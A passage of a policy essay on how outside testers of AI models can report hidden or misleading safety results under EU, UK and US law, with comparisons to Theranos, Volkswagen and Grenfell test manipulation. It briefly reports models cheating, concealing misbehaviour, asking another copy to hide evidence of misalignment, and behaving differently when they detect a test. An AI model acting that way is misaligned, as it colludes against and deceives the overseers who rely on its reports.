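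The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the channel or what came of their reports, so we don't know whether it works. Anonymity may protect an outside tester less than it protects an employee of a large developer. If only three people outside the company saw the biology result, the developer can guess who reported it without being given a name.

Until August 2026, confidentiality was the main protection for someone reporting a breach of the AI Act. The Directive now protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch advised in 2025 that national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection, but they wrote this before the channel opened. A cautious tester can report to both an EU body and a national authority.

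A separate complaints tool, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires users to identify themselves. Both individuals and organisations can use it, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. It is for complaints about AI systems, such as a chatbot, so it is less suited to a dispute about the testing of the underlying model.

### When the tester can go public

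Under the Directive, a tester can normally go public and stay protected only after reporting to an authority and waiting three months, or six in justified cases, without seeing appropriate action. The Directive requires this report even if an internal report has gone unanswered, although Koivula and Koch suggest that the internal report is enough.

The waiting period is a problem in pre-deployment testing. If the tester in Paris reports nine days before the release, the public will have had the model for almost three months by the authority's deadline.

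The Directive makes two exceptions. The tester can go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. They can also go public at once if they reasonably believe that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

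The case for the first exception would be strong if a developer were about to publish the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon, because it couldn't recall them. For a closed model, the developer could argue that the danger is neither imminent nor irreversible, because it can add safeguards or withdraw access within hours. A misleading sentence in a system card would rarely be urgent enough on its own.

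### A tester in London

The United Kingdom had left the EU before the Directive's deadline of December 2021 and never adopted it. Its main whistleblower law is Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which the Public Interest Disclosure Act added in 1998. A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence;
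- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list in April 2026, which does nothing for an AI tester.

The most useful provision for testers in the British law extends the 1996 Act to failures that happen abroad and to obligations under foreign law. A tester in London could therefore report that an American developer had broken SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. This matters because Parliament has passed no law that tells developers how to test advanced models.

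The danger category is also broader than California's, because a risk to one person is enough. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal held that a "likely" failure is more probable than not. The tester who fears a catastrophic but improbable attack should therefore argue that the release already endangers people, rather than that deaths are likely.

Under British law, a worker's report can concern someone other than their employer. The appeal tribunal accepted this in *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project* (2008), where a teacher had told the police about a man wanted for rape. A worker may also report directly to the person whose conduct is at issue, so in London the tester's email to the head of safety would be a protected disclosure if the tester met the other conditions.

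British law lacks a remedy against the developer. A testing organisation can't lawfully dismiss a tester for the email, but the developer can close the tester's account, because the Act restrains only employers and people acting for them. The Act's definition of "worker" includes some people supplied by one organisation to work for another, provided that someone other than the worker largely sets the terms. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that a junior doctor could have two employers for this purpose, the hospital trust and the body that ran his training.

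A tester embedded in a developer's London office could try the same argument if the developer set their hours, access and work rules. The developer would reply that the tester was there to assess it, and so never worked for it. A tester who used only an API would have almost no chance of succeeding with it.

Testers also have a limited choice of authorities to report to. The Act makes it easier to report to "prescribed persons", official bodies that the government lists by subject. They include the Information Commissioner for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for risks arising from work. The list has had no entry specifically for AI, and the AI Security Institute has not been on it. A misleading claim about bioweapons tests does not clearly fit any of the entries. The government sometimes amends the list, so a tester should check the current version.

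A tester who goes instead to a newspaper, or to the AI Office in Brussels, must meet stricter conditions. They must believe the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably overall. Usually, they must also have already told their employer, or have reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The conditions are looser if the failure is exceptionally serious.

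Campaigners have pressed for an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but Parliament has not created one. After the changes of 2025 and 2026, AI testers still have no official body to report to and no claim against the developer.

### A civil servant at the AI Security Institute

Testers at AISI work for a government department, and the 1996 Act protects most civil servants. When they tell a manager about a hidden result, they make a protected disclosure to their employer and inform the government at the same time. A developer would also find it hard to get a civil servant dismissed, but it could refuse to give AISI its next model. AISI has no power to demand access or block a release, so an internal report may lead only to a conversation with the developer.

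A civil servant takes a greater risk by going outside the government. A disclosure isn't protected if making it is a crime, and under the Official Secrets Act 1989 civil servants commit a crime if they make certain damaging disclosures about security, intelligence, defence or international relations. A test of whether a model can attack power stations might well produce such information. A tester at a private organisation is less likely to hold such secrets. The whistleblowing provisions don't protect staff employed for the purposes of the intelligence services, so someone on loan to AISI from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, might have no protection under them.

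### An American who reports to Brussels

If the tester is back in California, they can still use the channel, which AIWI confirms is open to people outside the EU. Because the developer sells its model in Europe, the AI Office can investigate the biology result, ask for the developer's documents and compare them with what the tester sent. A report could therefore have consequences for the developer.

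It would do little to protect the tester. AIWI writes that the EU would not protect someone based in California against retaliation. Koivula and Koch say protection requires a working relationship governed by EU law, which could include someone living in the EU on a foreign contract or living abroad on an EU contract. If METR hired an evaluator in Berlin, that person could be protected while colleagues in California were not, even if they had found the same problem together. The AI Office can offer those colleagues only confidentiality. In Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Koch compares this to practice in the United States, where regulators also accept tips from abroad but have little power to protect the people who send them.

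American law may not fill the gap. California's section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law, so it would not protect a report that mentioned only the AI Act. AIWI suggests that some Americans could use the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, through a separate procedure, if the company had misled its shareholders. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the programme's retaliation protection covers only people who have reported to the Commission. Even then, that protection applies to the tester's employer and probably not to the developer.

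An American tester who wants the EU to act should therefore consider also sending the same facts to California's Attorney General and describing them as a violation of SB 53. Section 1102.5 could then protect the tester against the testing organisation, but neither report would stop the developer from withdrawing access.

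## What may a tester under a confidentiality agreement say, and to whom?

Before a developer shares an unreleased model, it usually asks the testing organisation to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). This is reasonable, because a tester may learn how the developer trained the model or how its security works, which competitors and hackers would like to know. But an NDA can also cover the test results, so the tester in the biology case might face a lawsuit for telling anyone outside the developer that the model solved 31 of the 40 tasks.

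### What testing agreements control

An agreement normally settles what the tester must keep secret, whether the developer reviews the tester's report before publication, and what the developer may remove from it.

METR has been unusually open about its terms with OpenAI. Its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note that METR worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it writes that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

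That right covered a lot of the report. METR had relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to judge the model's abilities. Its view of the model's behaviour drew on internal incidents that OpenAI had described to it, some of which involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish any alarming conclusion it drew from this material. OpenAI did approve a report that described cheating and concealed misbehaviour, so it didn't remove all the bad news, but we can't tell what it would have done with a much worse report.

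An earlier METR report, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has the same note about the NDA. It forecast that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours for the next six months. METR checked the assumptions behind this forecast using information from OpenAI that the report describes only as confidential. METR had not independently verified this information and readers can't see it, so readers have to trust both OpenAI's account and METR's judgement of it.

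OpenAI has accepted other terms. Charnock and colleagues recount that, for METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. The report still left out some supporting context without marking each omission. For the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

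Testers have tried to standardise these terms. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Developers see SecureBio's public reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Under its arrangement with Anthropic, SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish, which fits these principles only if Anthropic uses that power solely to protect confidential information.

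Agreements can also leave future access undecided. METR's first on-site visit to Anthropic was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Under such an agreement, the developer can decline to invite the tester back without breaking a promise.

### Which American rules override secrecy?

A developer could sue a tester who disclosed a result for breach of contract, because the tester had promised to keep it secret. It could also sue for revealing a trade secret, meaning valuable information that the company had taken reasonable steps to protect. No American rule protects the tester from both claims for every kind of report.

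The strongest rule applies to reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The rule also applies outside employment, so an outside tester should be able to rely on it. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million because it had asked some clients to sign agreements that kept them from contacting the SEC voluntarily. Gitau and colleagues add that an agreement can break the rule even if it never stopped anyone from reporting.

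However, Rule 21F-17 covers only securities law, so it does nothing for a report to California's Attorney General about a breach of SB 53.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress passed in 2016, an individual can't be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, as long as the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers suspected violations of any law, and the person doesn't have to work for the company that owns the secret. The tester could therefore send the biology result to the Attorney General as evidence that the developer had broken SB 53.

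The immunity protects individuals, so a testing organisation that sent the same report in its own name might not be covered. The officials must also be American, which excludes the AI Office in Brussels. The immunity applies only to claims under trade secret law, so the developer could still sue for breach of contract.

A tester sued for breach of contract would probably have to rely on public policy. American courts can refuse to enforce a promise if enforcing it would harm the public. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying* (1972), a surveying firm agreed to measure its clients' oil well and keep the result confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's property, and the firm told the neighbour. When the clients sued for breach of contract, a federal appeal court ruled against them because public policy favours the disclosure of crime.

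The surveyors were in much the same position as an outside tester who finds something a client wants to hide. But the court regarded the activity in that case as criminal, whereas breaking SB 53 leads to a civil penalty. A judge might also be less sympathetic to a tester who handed over thousands of confidential files when one email would have shown the problem.

In California, section 1102.5 forbids employers to have policies that stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the government. A Californian testing organisation therefore can't enforce a developer's secrecy terms against its own staff to prevent such a report.

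### A danger that breaks no law

All of these rules concern actual or suspected violations of law. Imagine a developer whose models fall below SB 53's computing threshold. It has published no safety framework and made no claims about biology. An outside tester finds that its next model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the developer decides to release the model anyway.

The tester may have found something worse than a misleading sentence in a system card, but has less legal protection for reporting it. A court might still refuse to enforce the NDA because of the danger to the public, but the tester can't rely on that.

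Legal advice can narrow this gap, because a danger that seems lawful to an engineer may involve a broken contract with a government buyer or a misleading statement to customers. The immunity covers confidential disclosures made to a lawyer to investigate a suspected violation, so a tester who suspects one can show the lawyer the evidence before deciding whether to report. For technical questions, AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information.

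The federal bill, S.1792, would go further. It would protect reports of some dangers that break no law and stop an employer from using an NDA against anyone who makes such a report. But a developer isn't normally an outside tester's employer. Gitau and colleagues note that a broad NDA can frighten people into silence even if no court would enforce it. They would forbid employers to impose terms that a person could reasonably read as banning protected reports. Because they also define covered people and employers more widely, the rule would apply to a developer's agreement with an outside tester.

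### Telling the developer's safety lead

Reporting to the developer's head of safety is usually the easiest option under a confidentiality agreement, because the company already has a right to the information. The tester should still leave out anything learned under an agreement with another developer, such as how that developer's unreleased model did on the same test.

The safety lead can still act before the release, but may have reasons to play down a result that would cost the company money. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the lead may lack the influence over senior management to get anything done.

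An employee who uses the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires must receive monthly updates, according to LawAI. An outside tester has no right to use this channel. Even if a tester were allowed to use it, they might not stay anonymous, since LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report.

### Telling the board

The board can overrule the managers who want to release a model. Under SB 53, a large developer must tell its board every quarter about reports made through the internal channel and how the company responded. Those updates might not include a concern that an outside tester had emailed to the head of safety, and they could come long after the release.

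Writing to a director keeps the information inside the company, but the NDA may name one contact person and forbid the tester to approach anyone else. The tester should check this before signing. Some developers also have a specialised body for serious concerns, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body is more useful if it is independent of management and can make the company act.

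### Telling a state attorney general or a federal authority

An authority can demand documents that the tester has never seen. For a suspected violation of SB 53, California's Attorney General is the obvious choice, since only that office can sue for the law's civil penalties. The office runs a whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate authority. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, so a tester can also report a violation to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

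It is harder to know where to report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 lets certain employees report one to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but not to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office deals with critical safety incidents. According to LawAI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these dangers. A tester could send a detailed warning to an official who has neither the power to act on it nor the expertise to judge it.

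LawAI also found no requirement that these authorities keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The SEC, by contrast, accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. If a tip leads to more than $1 million in penalties, the whistleblower can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. A tester with evidence that a developer misled its investors therefore has a financial reason to choose the SEC, although another authority may be better at judging the danger.

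### Telling Congress

Members of Congress can question a company's executives in public and demand its documents, whether or not anyone has broken the law. They can also change the law, which an attorney general can't do. But they can't fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model.

Legal protection for a tester who reports to a member of Congress is uncertain. A member of Congress probably counts as a federal official under the trade secret immunity, but the tester still has to suspect a violation of law and make the disclosure in confidence. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" in SB 53 includes members of Congress. S.1792 would settle the question for the people it covers, because it expressly protects reports to Congress.

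A tester also can't control what a politician does with the information. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court confirmed the next year that the Constitution protected him from liability. A member of Congress who received a confidential biology result could read it out in the same way. The tester might have hoped for this, but it could also reveal details that would help someone build a weapon.

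### Telling the public

Going public carries the greatest legal risk. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public warnings, even when the danger is imminent, and S.1792 has no provision for them. The trade secret immunity covers only confidential disclosures, so it would not cover a newspaper interview.

A tester can sometimes inform the public without breaking the agreement. Once the developer has released the model, the tester can rerun the test on the public version and publish the new result, if the terms of use allow it. This works well for a problem that any user can reproduce, but not in the biology case, where the public version may refuse most of the questions.

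AIWI and CARMA published two papers in July 2026 that give opposite advice on whether the law should protect going public. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, accept that international best practice protects public disclosure of urgent danger or persistently ignored wrongdoing, but they don't recommend such protection for American law because it would be unprecedented there. Gitau and colleagues, who include both Ganz and Koch, also call it unprecedented but recommend it anyway. They would protect a person who went public after an earlier report had produced no adequate action within a reasonable time. They would also protect someone who reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information.

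Neither paper explains the disagreement. It may be tactical, since one is a general guide for legislators and the other proposes changes to a particular bill. Both also make the idea sound newer than it is. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter that the government planned to stop putting marshals on certain overnight flights. Federal whistleblower law protected him because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. He worked for the government, so the case doesn't help a private tester, but it shows that American law can protect someone who warns the public through the press.

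I find the conditional proposal more convincing. A tester who learns nine days before a release that a model is dangerous may not get an answer from any authority in time. The conditions, which resemble those in the EU's Whistleblower Directive, would still make going public a last resort in most cases. Congress could also limit the protection to what the public needs to know, which would cover a warning that a model is dangerous but not the method for misusing it.

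### Writing better terms into the agreement

Developers and testers can agree on disclosure terms without waiting for Congress. Charnock and colleagues propose terms for embedded assessments, most of which would also work for ordinary pre-deployment testing. The tester would keep editorial control of the report. The developer could check it for factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was embarrassing. The tester would state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

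The agreement would also contain a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action against testers for good-faith work within the agreed scope. This would cover testing and reporting through the agreed process, but not secretly copying the model's weights. As Charnock and colleagues define it, the safe harbour covers only legal action, so a developer could keep this promise and still close the tester's account. Testers who want protection against that would need to ask for it separately.

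Charnock and colleagues also propose that agreements preserve any whistleblowing rights that already apply. An outside tester has few such rights against a developer, so this clause alone would achieve little. The confidentiality exceptions and protection against retaliation they suggest matter more, because the law often doesn't provide them. To close the gap described above, the exceptions should name the authorities a tester can contact and cover serious dangers as well as violations of law.

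Developers may want to know about a report before the tester sends it, which would let them remove unnecessary secrets. But a long notice period could delay the report until after the model is released. If the tester had to give 14 days' notice and the release was nine days away, the authority would hear about the danger five days after the public got the model.

Charnock and colleagues propose that testers escalate serious findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. They would add a government body for exceptional cases, but expect this to be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. They do not specify which findings should trigger each stage. The agreement should therefore at least set deadlines, or a developer could hold a warning at the first stage until after the release.

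The testing organisation would normally handle this process, but its director might decide not to escalate because the organisation depends on the developer for access. Charnock and colleagues therefore want individual evaluators to be able to report serious concerns to an authority without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation.

### Would developers give such testers less access?

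A developer takes a risk when it lets in testers who may report it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that, as long as assessments are voluntary, this risk could burden well-meaning developers and spare those that refuse to take part. An NDA doesn't remove the risk, since a court can order a tester to hand over records. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One produce a consultant's confidential report on a security breach at the bank.

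A test can give less assurance if the developer can suppress bad news. How much less depends on what the developer can do to the report. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious problem, and a tester finds it in 80% of those 30 and never raises a false alarm. The tester will report a problem in 24 models and write clean reports on the other 76, including 6 that do have a problem.

- If the developers publish every report unaltered, a clean report leaves a chance of 6/76, or about 8%, that the model has a problem.
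- If they can block bad reports but not edit them, a clean report is just as reliable. But the other 24 models look the same as models that nobody tested.
- If each developer hires three independent testers and publishes only one clean report, the chance of a problem rises to about 17%.
- If they can cut the bad finding and publish the rest, all 100 reports look clean and the chance is 30%, as if nobody had tested the models.

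So the reply is right about a developer that can edit a report or choose among several, but a right to block a report does less damage if readers know that the test happened. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings of an assessment but not its purpose and dates. If developers blocked all 24 bad reports and, to protect secrets, a tenth of the clean ones, about 78% of the blocked reports would concern a model with a problem, so readers could treat a blocked report as a warning.

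The calculation leaves out the main benefit of confidential testing, which is that the developer can fix what the tester finds. During METR's first visit, Anthropic took less than a day to fix a fault that had left some of its AI agents unmonitored. If a right to report halved the number of tests, developers might find fewer problems and the public could be worse off. We don't know how large that effect would be.

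A developer that fixes problems quickly would lose little from a narrow exception for confidential reports to an authority. The authority would hear mainly about problems that other developers had refused to fix, and competitors would learn nothing. A right to go public would hurt the developer more, which is a good reason to keep conditions on it. The *Frontier Risk Report* shows that four large developers were willing to share non-public information without controlling what METR published. They might be less willing to let testers report a finding to the government, but a developer that refuses even a confidential exception for serious dangers is asking the public to trust the developer's own judgement.

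## How have other industries dealt with manipulated tests?

Companies in older industries have also hidden failed tests and rigged the ones they passed, and they have been exposed in different ways. Staff at the blood-testing company Theranos complained to laboratory regulators. Researchers in West Virginia drove Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads and measured the exhaust. In London, a public inquiry pieced together what had happened in a series of fire tests, but only after the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017 had killed 72 people.

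### Theranos and the proficiency rule

Theranos, a Californian startup once valued at $9 billion, claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. It used its own device, the Edison, for some tests and other companies' machines for the rest. American laboratories must take proficiency tests for many of the substances they measure. An outside programme sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades each on how close its results are to the expected values.

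The Wall Street Journal published former employees' account of these tests in October 2015. They recalled that early in 2014 Theranos ran some of the samples on both Edisons and commercial machines, and that the results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker of prostate cancer. By their account, managers then told staff to stop running the samples on Edisons and to report only the commercial machines' results, although Theranos was using Edisons for patients. Theranos denied breaking any rules.

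Theranos had an arguable scientific case, which chemists could have debated for months. Proficiency samples can behave differently from fresh blood in an unusual device like its Edison, and no other laboratory had Edisons to compare results with. KQED quotes a statement in which Theranos welcomed the regulators' review of its "alternative proficiency testing processes" for its own technology.

A federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.801, requires a laboratory to test proficiency samples the same way it tests patients' samples, with its routine methods, usual staff and usual number of repeats. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces the regulation, has codes for breaches, such as D2006. In 2014 CMS listed one laboratory whose certificate it was revoking partly for improperly referring proficiency tests, which usually means sending the samples to another laboratory.

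An employee therefore only had to know which machine tested patients' blood and which tested the proficiency samples, without having to prove that the Edison was inaccurate or that managers meant to deceive anyone. Tyler Shultz, an employee, described the practice to New York's laboratory regulators under an alias in 2014, and an official replied that it would violate state and federal requirements. Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, complained to CMS in September 2015.

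In its sanctions letter, CMS called the inspection that ended that December a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly a response to a complaint. Fortune (2016) reports that CMS gave the laboratory ten days to show that it had removed an immediate danger to patients. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* lists the five most serious deficiencies, and proficiency testing is not among them. The inspectors also examined Theranos's records. According to BioPharma Dive, 29% of quality-control checks on the Edison fell outside the company's own limits. If a laboratory sets its limits at two standard deviations from the expected value, as many do, chance alone puts only about 5% of checks outside them. Cheung later testified at the trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, that staff sometimes deleted outlying readings when a check failed, so the true failure rate may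 have been higher.

The complaint helped bring in inspectors, who found serious faults that it may not have mentioned. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016.

Shultz and Cheung were also in a better legal position than most outside AI testers, because they had worked for the company they reported and California's section 1102.5 protects employees. Theranos's lawyers still pursued Shultz over suspected leaks to the press, and he has said his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

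### Volkswagen and the cars anyone could test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the clues the software used, such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. Steering position helps identify a test because a car in a laboratory runs on rollers, where its wheels turn without anyone steering.

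The EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year, and neither its tests nor the manufacturers' own checks on cars in use had shown a problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, then commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 by driving them with portable measuring equipment on board.

In road tests reported in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the standard in the laboratory. A BMW in the same road tests mostly met the standard, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the driving for the Volkswagens' results. The EPA later put the emissions of Volkswagen's smaller diesels at up to 40 times the standard. Over a year of 12,000 miles, a car at the limit of 0.07 grams per mile would emit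 0.84 kilograms, and a car at 40 times the limit would emit 33.6 kilograms.

The researchers had found a discrepancy but could not show what caused it. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the regulators investigated further and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software. The Clean Air Act already prohibited such a "defeat device". In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

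The university's researchers didn't need whistleblower protection against Volkswagen because they didn't work for the company, owed it no confidentiality and needed nothing from it. Anyone could buy or rent a Jetta, and Volkswagen couldn't take the cars off the road if it disliked a result. If it had frightened one laboratory into silence, another could have repeated the test.

Someone who tests an unreleased AI model has none of these advantages, because the developer controls all access to it. Once the model is released, independent researchers are closer to the position of the university's researchers, especially if they can download the weights. But a developer can still change a closed model quickly.

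AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, but this is weaker evidence against the developer than Volkswagen's software was against Volkswagen, because a model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, while somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software.

Outsiders were free to test the cars, but that didn't help them discover the cheating quickly, either. The first affected cars were 2009 models, so Volkswagen had been selling them for about six years when the EPA issued its notice. An engineer who knew about the software could have told the regulator much earlier.

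### Grenfell Tower and the hidden fire tests

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines how manufacturers tested and sold the materials on the tower's outer walls. The fire spread quickly mainly because the aluminium panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that fuelled the flames. A French company, Arconic, sold the panels as Reynobond 55 PE. Celotex made much of the foam insulation behind them.

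In December 2004 a French laboratory ran two fire tests on Reynobond 55 PE cladding panels for Arconic. Flat panels fixed with rivets appeared to achieve Class B, a fairly good fire rating. The other test used panels folded into cassettes and hung on rails, the form later used on Grenfell Tower. The laboratory stopped that test after 850 seconds because the panels were releasing too much heat. Arconic dismissed the cassette result as a fluke and told customers that the panels were Class B however they were fixed.

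This is the fire-safety equivalent of publishing only the favourable run. Under the European test standard, a laboratory tested at least three specimens and took the average. If the average fell short, the laboratory could test two more and discard the highest and lowest results. Arconic could have used this procedure to check whether the cassette result was a fluke, but it did no further cassette tests at the time. In later tests, no version of the product met Class B.

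Arconic then applied to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body whose certificates reassure builders. Arconic's contract with the BBA required it to disclose any available test data. When the BBA asked for fire data on the standard panel, Arconic sent only the riveted result. The inquiry concluded that the company had "deliberately and dishonestly" concealed the difference. Someone at Arconic could have pointed to the contract, as a Theranos employee could point to a regulation, but nobody told the BBA. Arconic's representative accepted that, without the Grenfell fire, the cassette result would probably have stayed secret.

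Arconic also relied on results for an older product, Reynobond 160 PE, which a British laboratory had tested in 1997. The newer panel had a different core and different coatings, and the laboratory had stated that its results applied only to the specimens tested. In July 2006 Colin Southgate, Arconic's British sales representative for the panels, warned senior colleagues that the old certificate didn't cover the newer product. He admitted that the company had given customers certificates for the wrong products to see if that would satisfy them. Arconic arranged tests on two other versions but apparently none on the one he had warned about. An AI developer does much the same if it presents results from an early checkpoint as results for the released model.

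Celotex altered a test to pass it. In February 2014 its insulation failed a large-scale fire test when flames rose above the test rig after 26 minutes. For a second attempt in May, the company used thicker cladding and narrower gaps. It also added fireproof magnesium oxide boards at the top of the rig and beside the upper temperature sensors, which had to stay below 600°C. Thinner cladding panels covered the boards, and the system passed.

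The AI counterpart is a test that predictably understates what a model can do. In both cases, the people who design the test know which way their changes will push the result. Readers can still judge an unrealistic test if the report describes it accurately. Celotex's managers saw slides that listed the boards, but the company then had a second set made "for general business use" that mentioned neither the boards nor the failed test.

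### The laboratory that went along with it

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), an independent laboratory, ran both Celotex tests. Its report on the second did not mention the boards. The inquiry found that the BRE officer in charge had known about them and deliberately omitted them to help Celotex. He denied this, and the inquiry found no evidence that he stood to gain personally. Two colleagues who reviewed the report missed the omission, although one of its photographs showed the boards.

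Celotex had asked BRE to remove that photograph. BRE left it in, and Celotex decided not to press the point in case BRE corrected the text as well.

The inquiry attributed this conduct to BRE gradually growing too close to its clients, and said that "scientific rigour and independence were sacrificed in favour of financial sustainability." The BBA failed in a different way, by agreeing to certify Arconic's panel without regard to how it was fixed, although the European fire test could be run only on panels prepared for one kind of fixing or the other. It then accepted the riveted result as if it applied to both.

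Protecting outside testers from retaliation would not have solved the problem at BRE, where the person who knew most was helping the client. An AI developer's outside testers could face similar pressure, since they depend on the developer for access and sometimes for money. Someone may therefore need to report the testing organisation as well as the developer.

The inquiry could establish all this because records survived, including delivery notes, internal emails, slides, and video from the BRE officer's head-mounted camera. Arconic's most important witness refused to give evidence, citing a French law against disclosing commercial information for use in foreign proceedings. British police still obtained company documents through European Investigation Orders.

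### What AI testing lacks

The table compares two of these cases with AI testing. Volkswagen is not included because the researchers could test its cars without an insider's help.

| What a report needs | Theranos | Grenfell Tower | AI testing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding test standard | Test proficiency samples like patients' samples | Fixed fire tests and pass marks | No fixed test; developers largely choose their own |
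| An authority able to check | CMS could inspect the laboratory | The certifier relied on what the manufacturer sent | The EU's AI Office can demand documents; American powers are narrower |
| Records | Quality-control data | Emails, slides, photographs and video | Mostly in the developer's hands |
| A protected route | Employees could complain to regulators | Nobody is known to have reported outside the companies | Mainly for employees in the US; wider in the EU |

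In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare AI testing with fields such as accounting, aviation and food safety. Some of these researchers work for METR or Apollo Research, which might gain from more outside auditing. They describe AI assessments as one-off snapshots, usually done under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately. Evaluators have days or weeks, while aviation certification takes months. The pass/fail criteria are often implicit, so a tester may struggle to say exactly what a developer got wrong.

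Even basic records of an AI test can be unreliable, because a tester who sends prompts through an API may not know which version of the model answered them. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. A fire laboratory, by contrast, can photograph the panel before burning it.

They wrote in January 2026, before METR gained employee-level access to Anthropic. Their description of access is therefore partly out of date, but there are still no agreed pass marks.

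The older industries are not presented as models to copy. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the firm had good reason to keep Enron happy. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, American regulators had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

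Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet technically and organisationally feasible. In the meantime, they see whistleblower protection as a complement to audits, because companies are less likely to make misleading statements if their staff can safely report them to the government. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms. Such a body might have noticed that the photograph in BRE's report contradicted the text.

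### No settled test to break

The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because AI developers have no fixed limit to meet. The Clean Air Act set one in grams per mile, and the British fire test had one in degrees. A tester who thinks a model should have been given ten attempts instead of one has no rule to cite, whereas the Theranos chemist could cite the rule on proficiency testing. The tester's complaint may be right, but the developer can answer that experts disagree.

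Legislators might not have to wait until scientists agree on the best way to test AI. The proficiency rule requires a laboratory to use the same method in the test as it uses for patients, but doesn't specify the best way to measure vitamin D. A similar rule for AI could require developers to test the version they release, with at least the tools their customers get, and to disclose any difference. An outside tester could then report a breach by comparing two sets of settings, without proving what the right score was.

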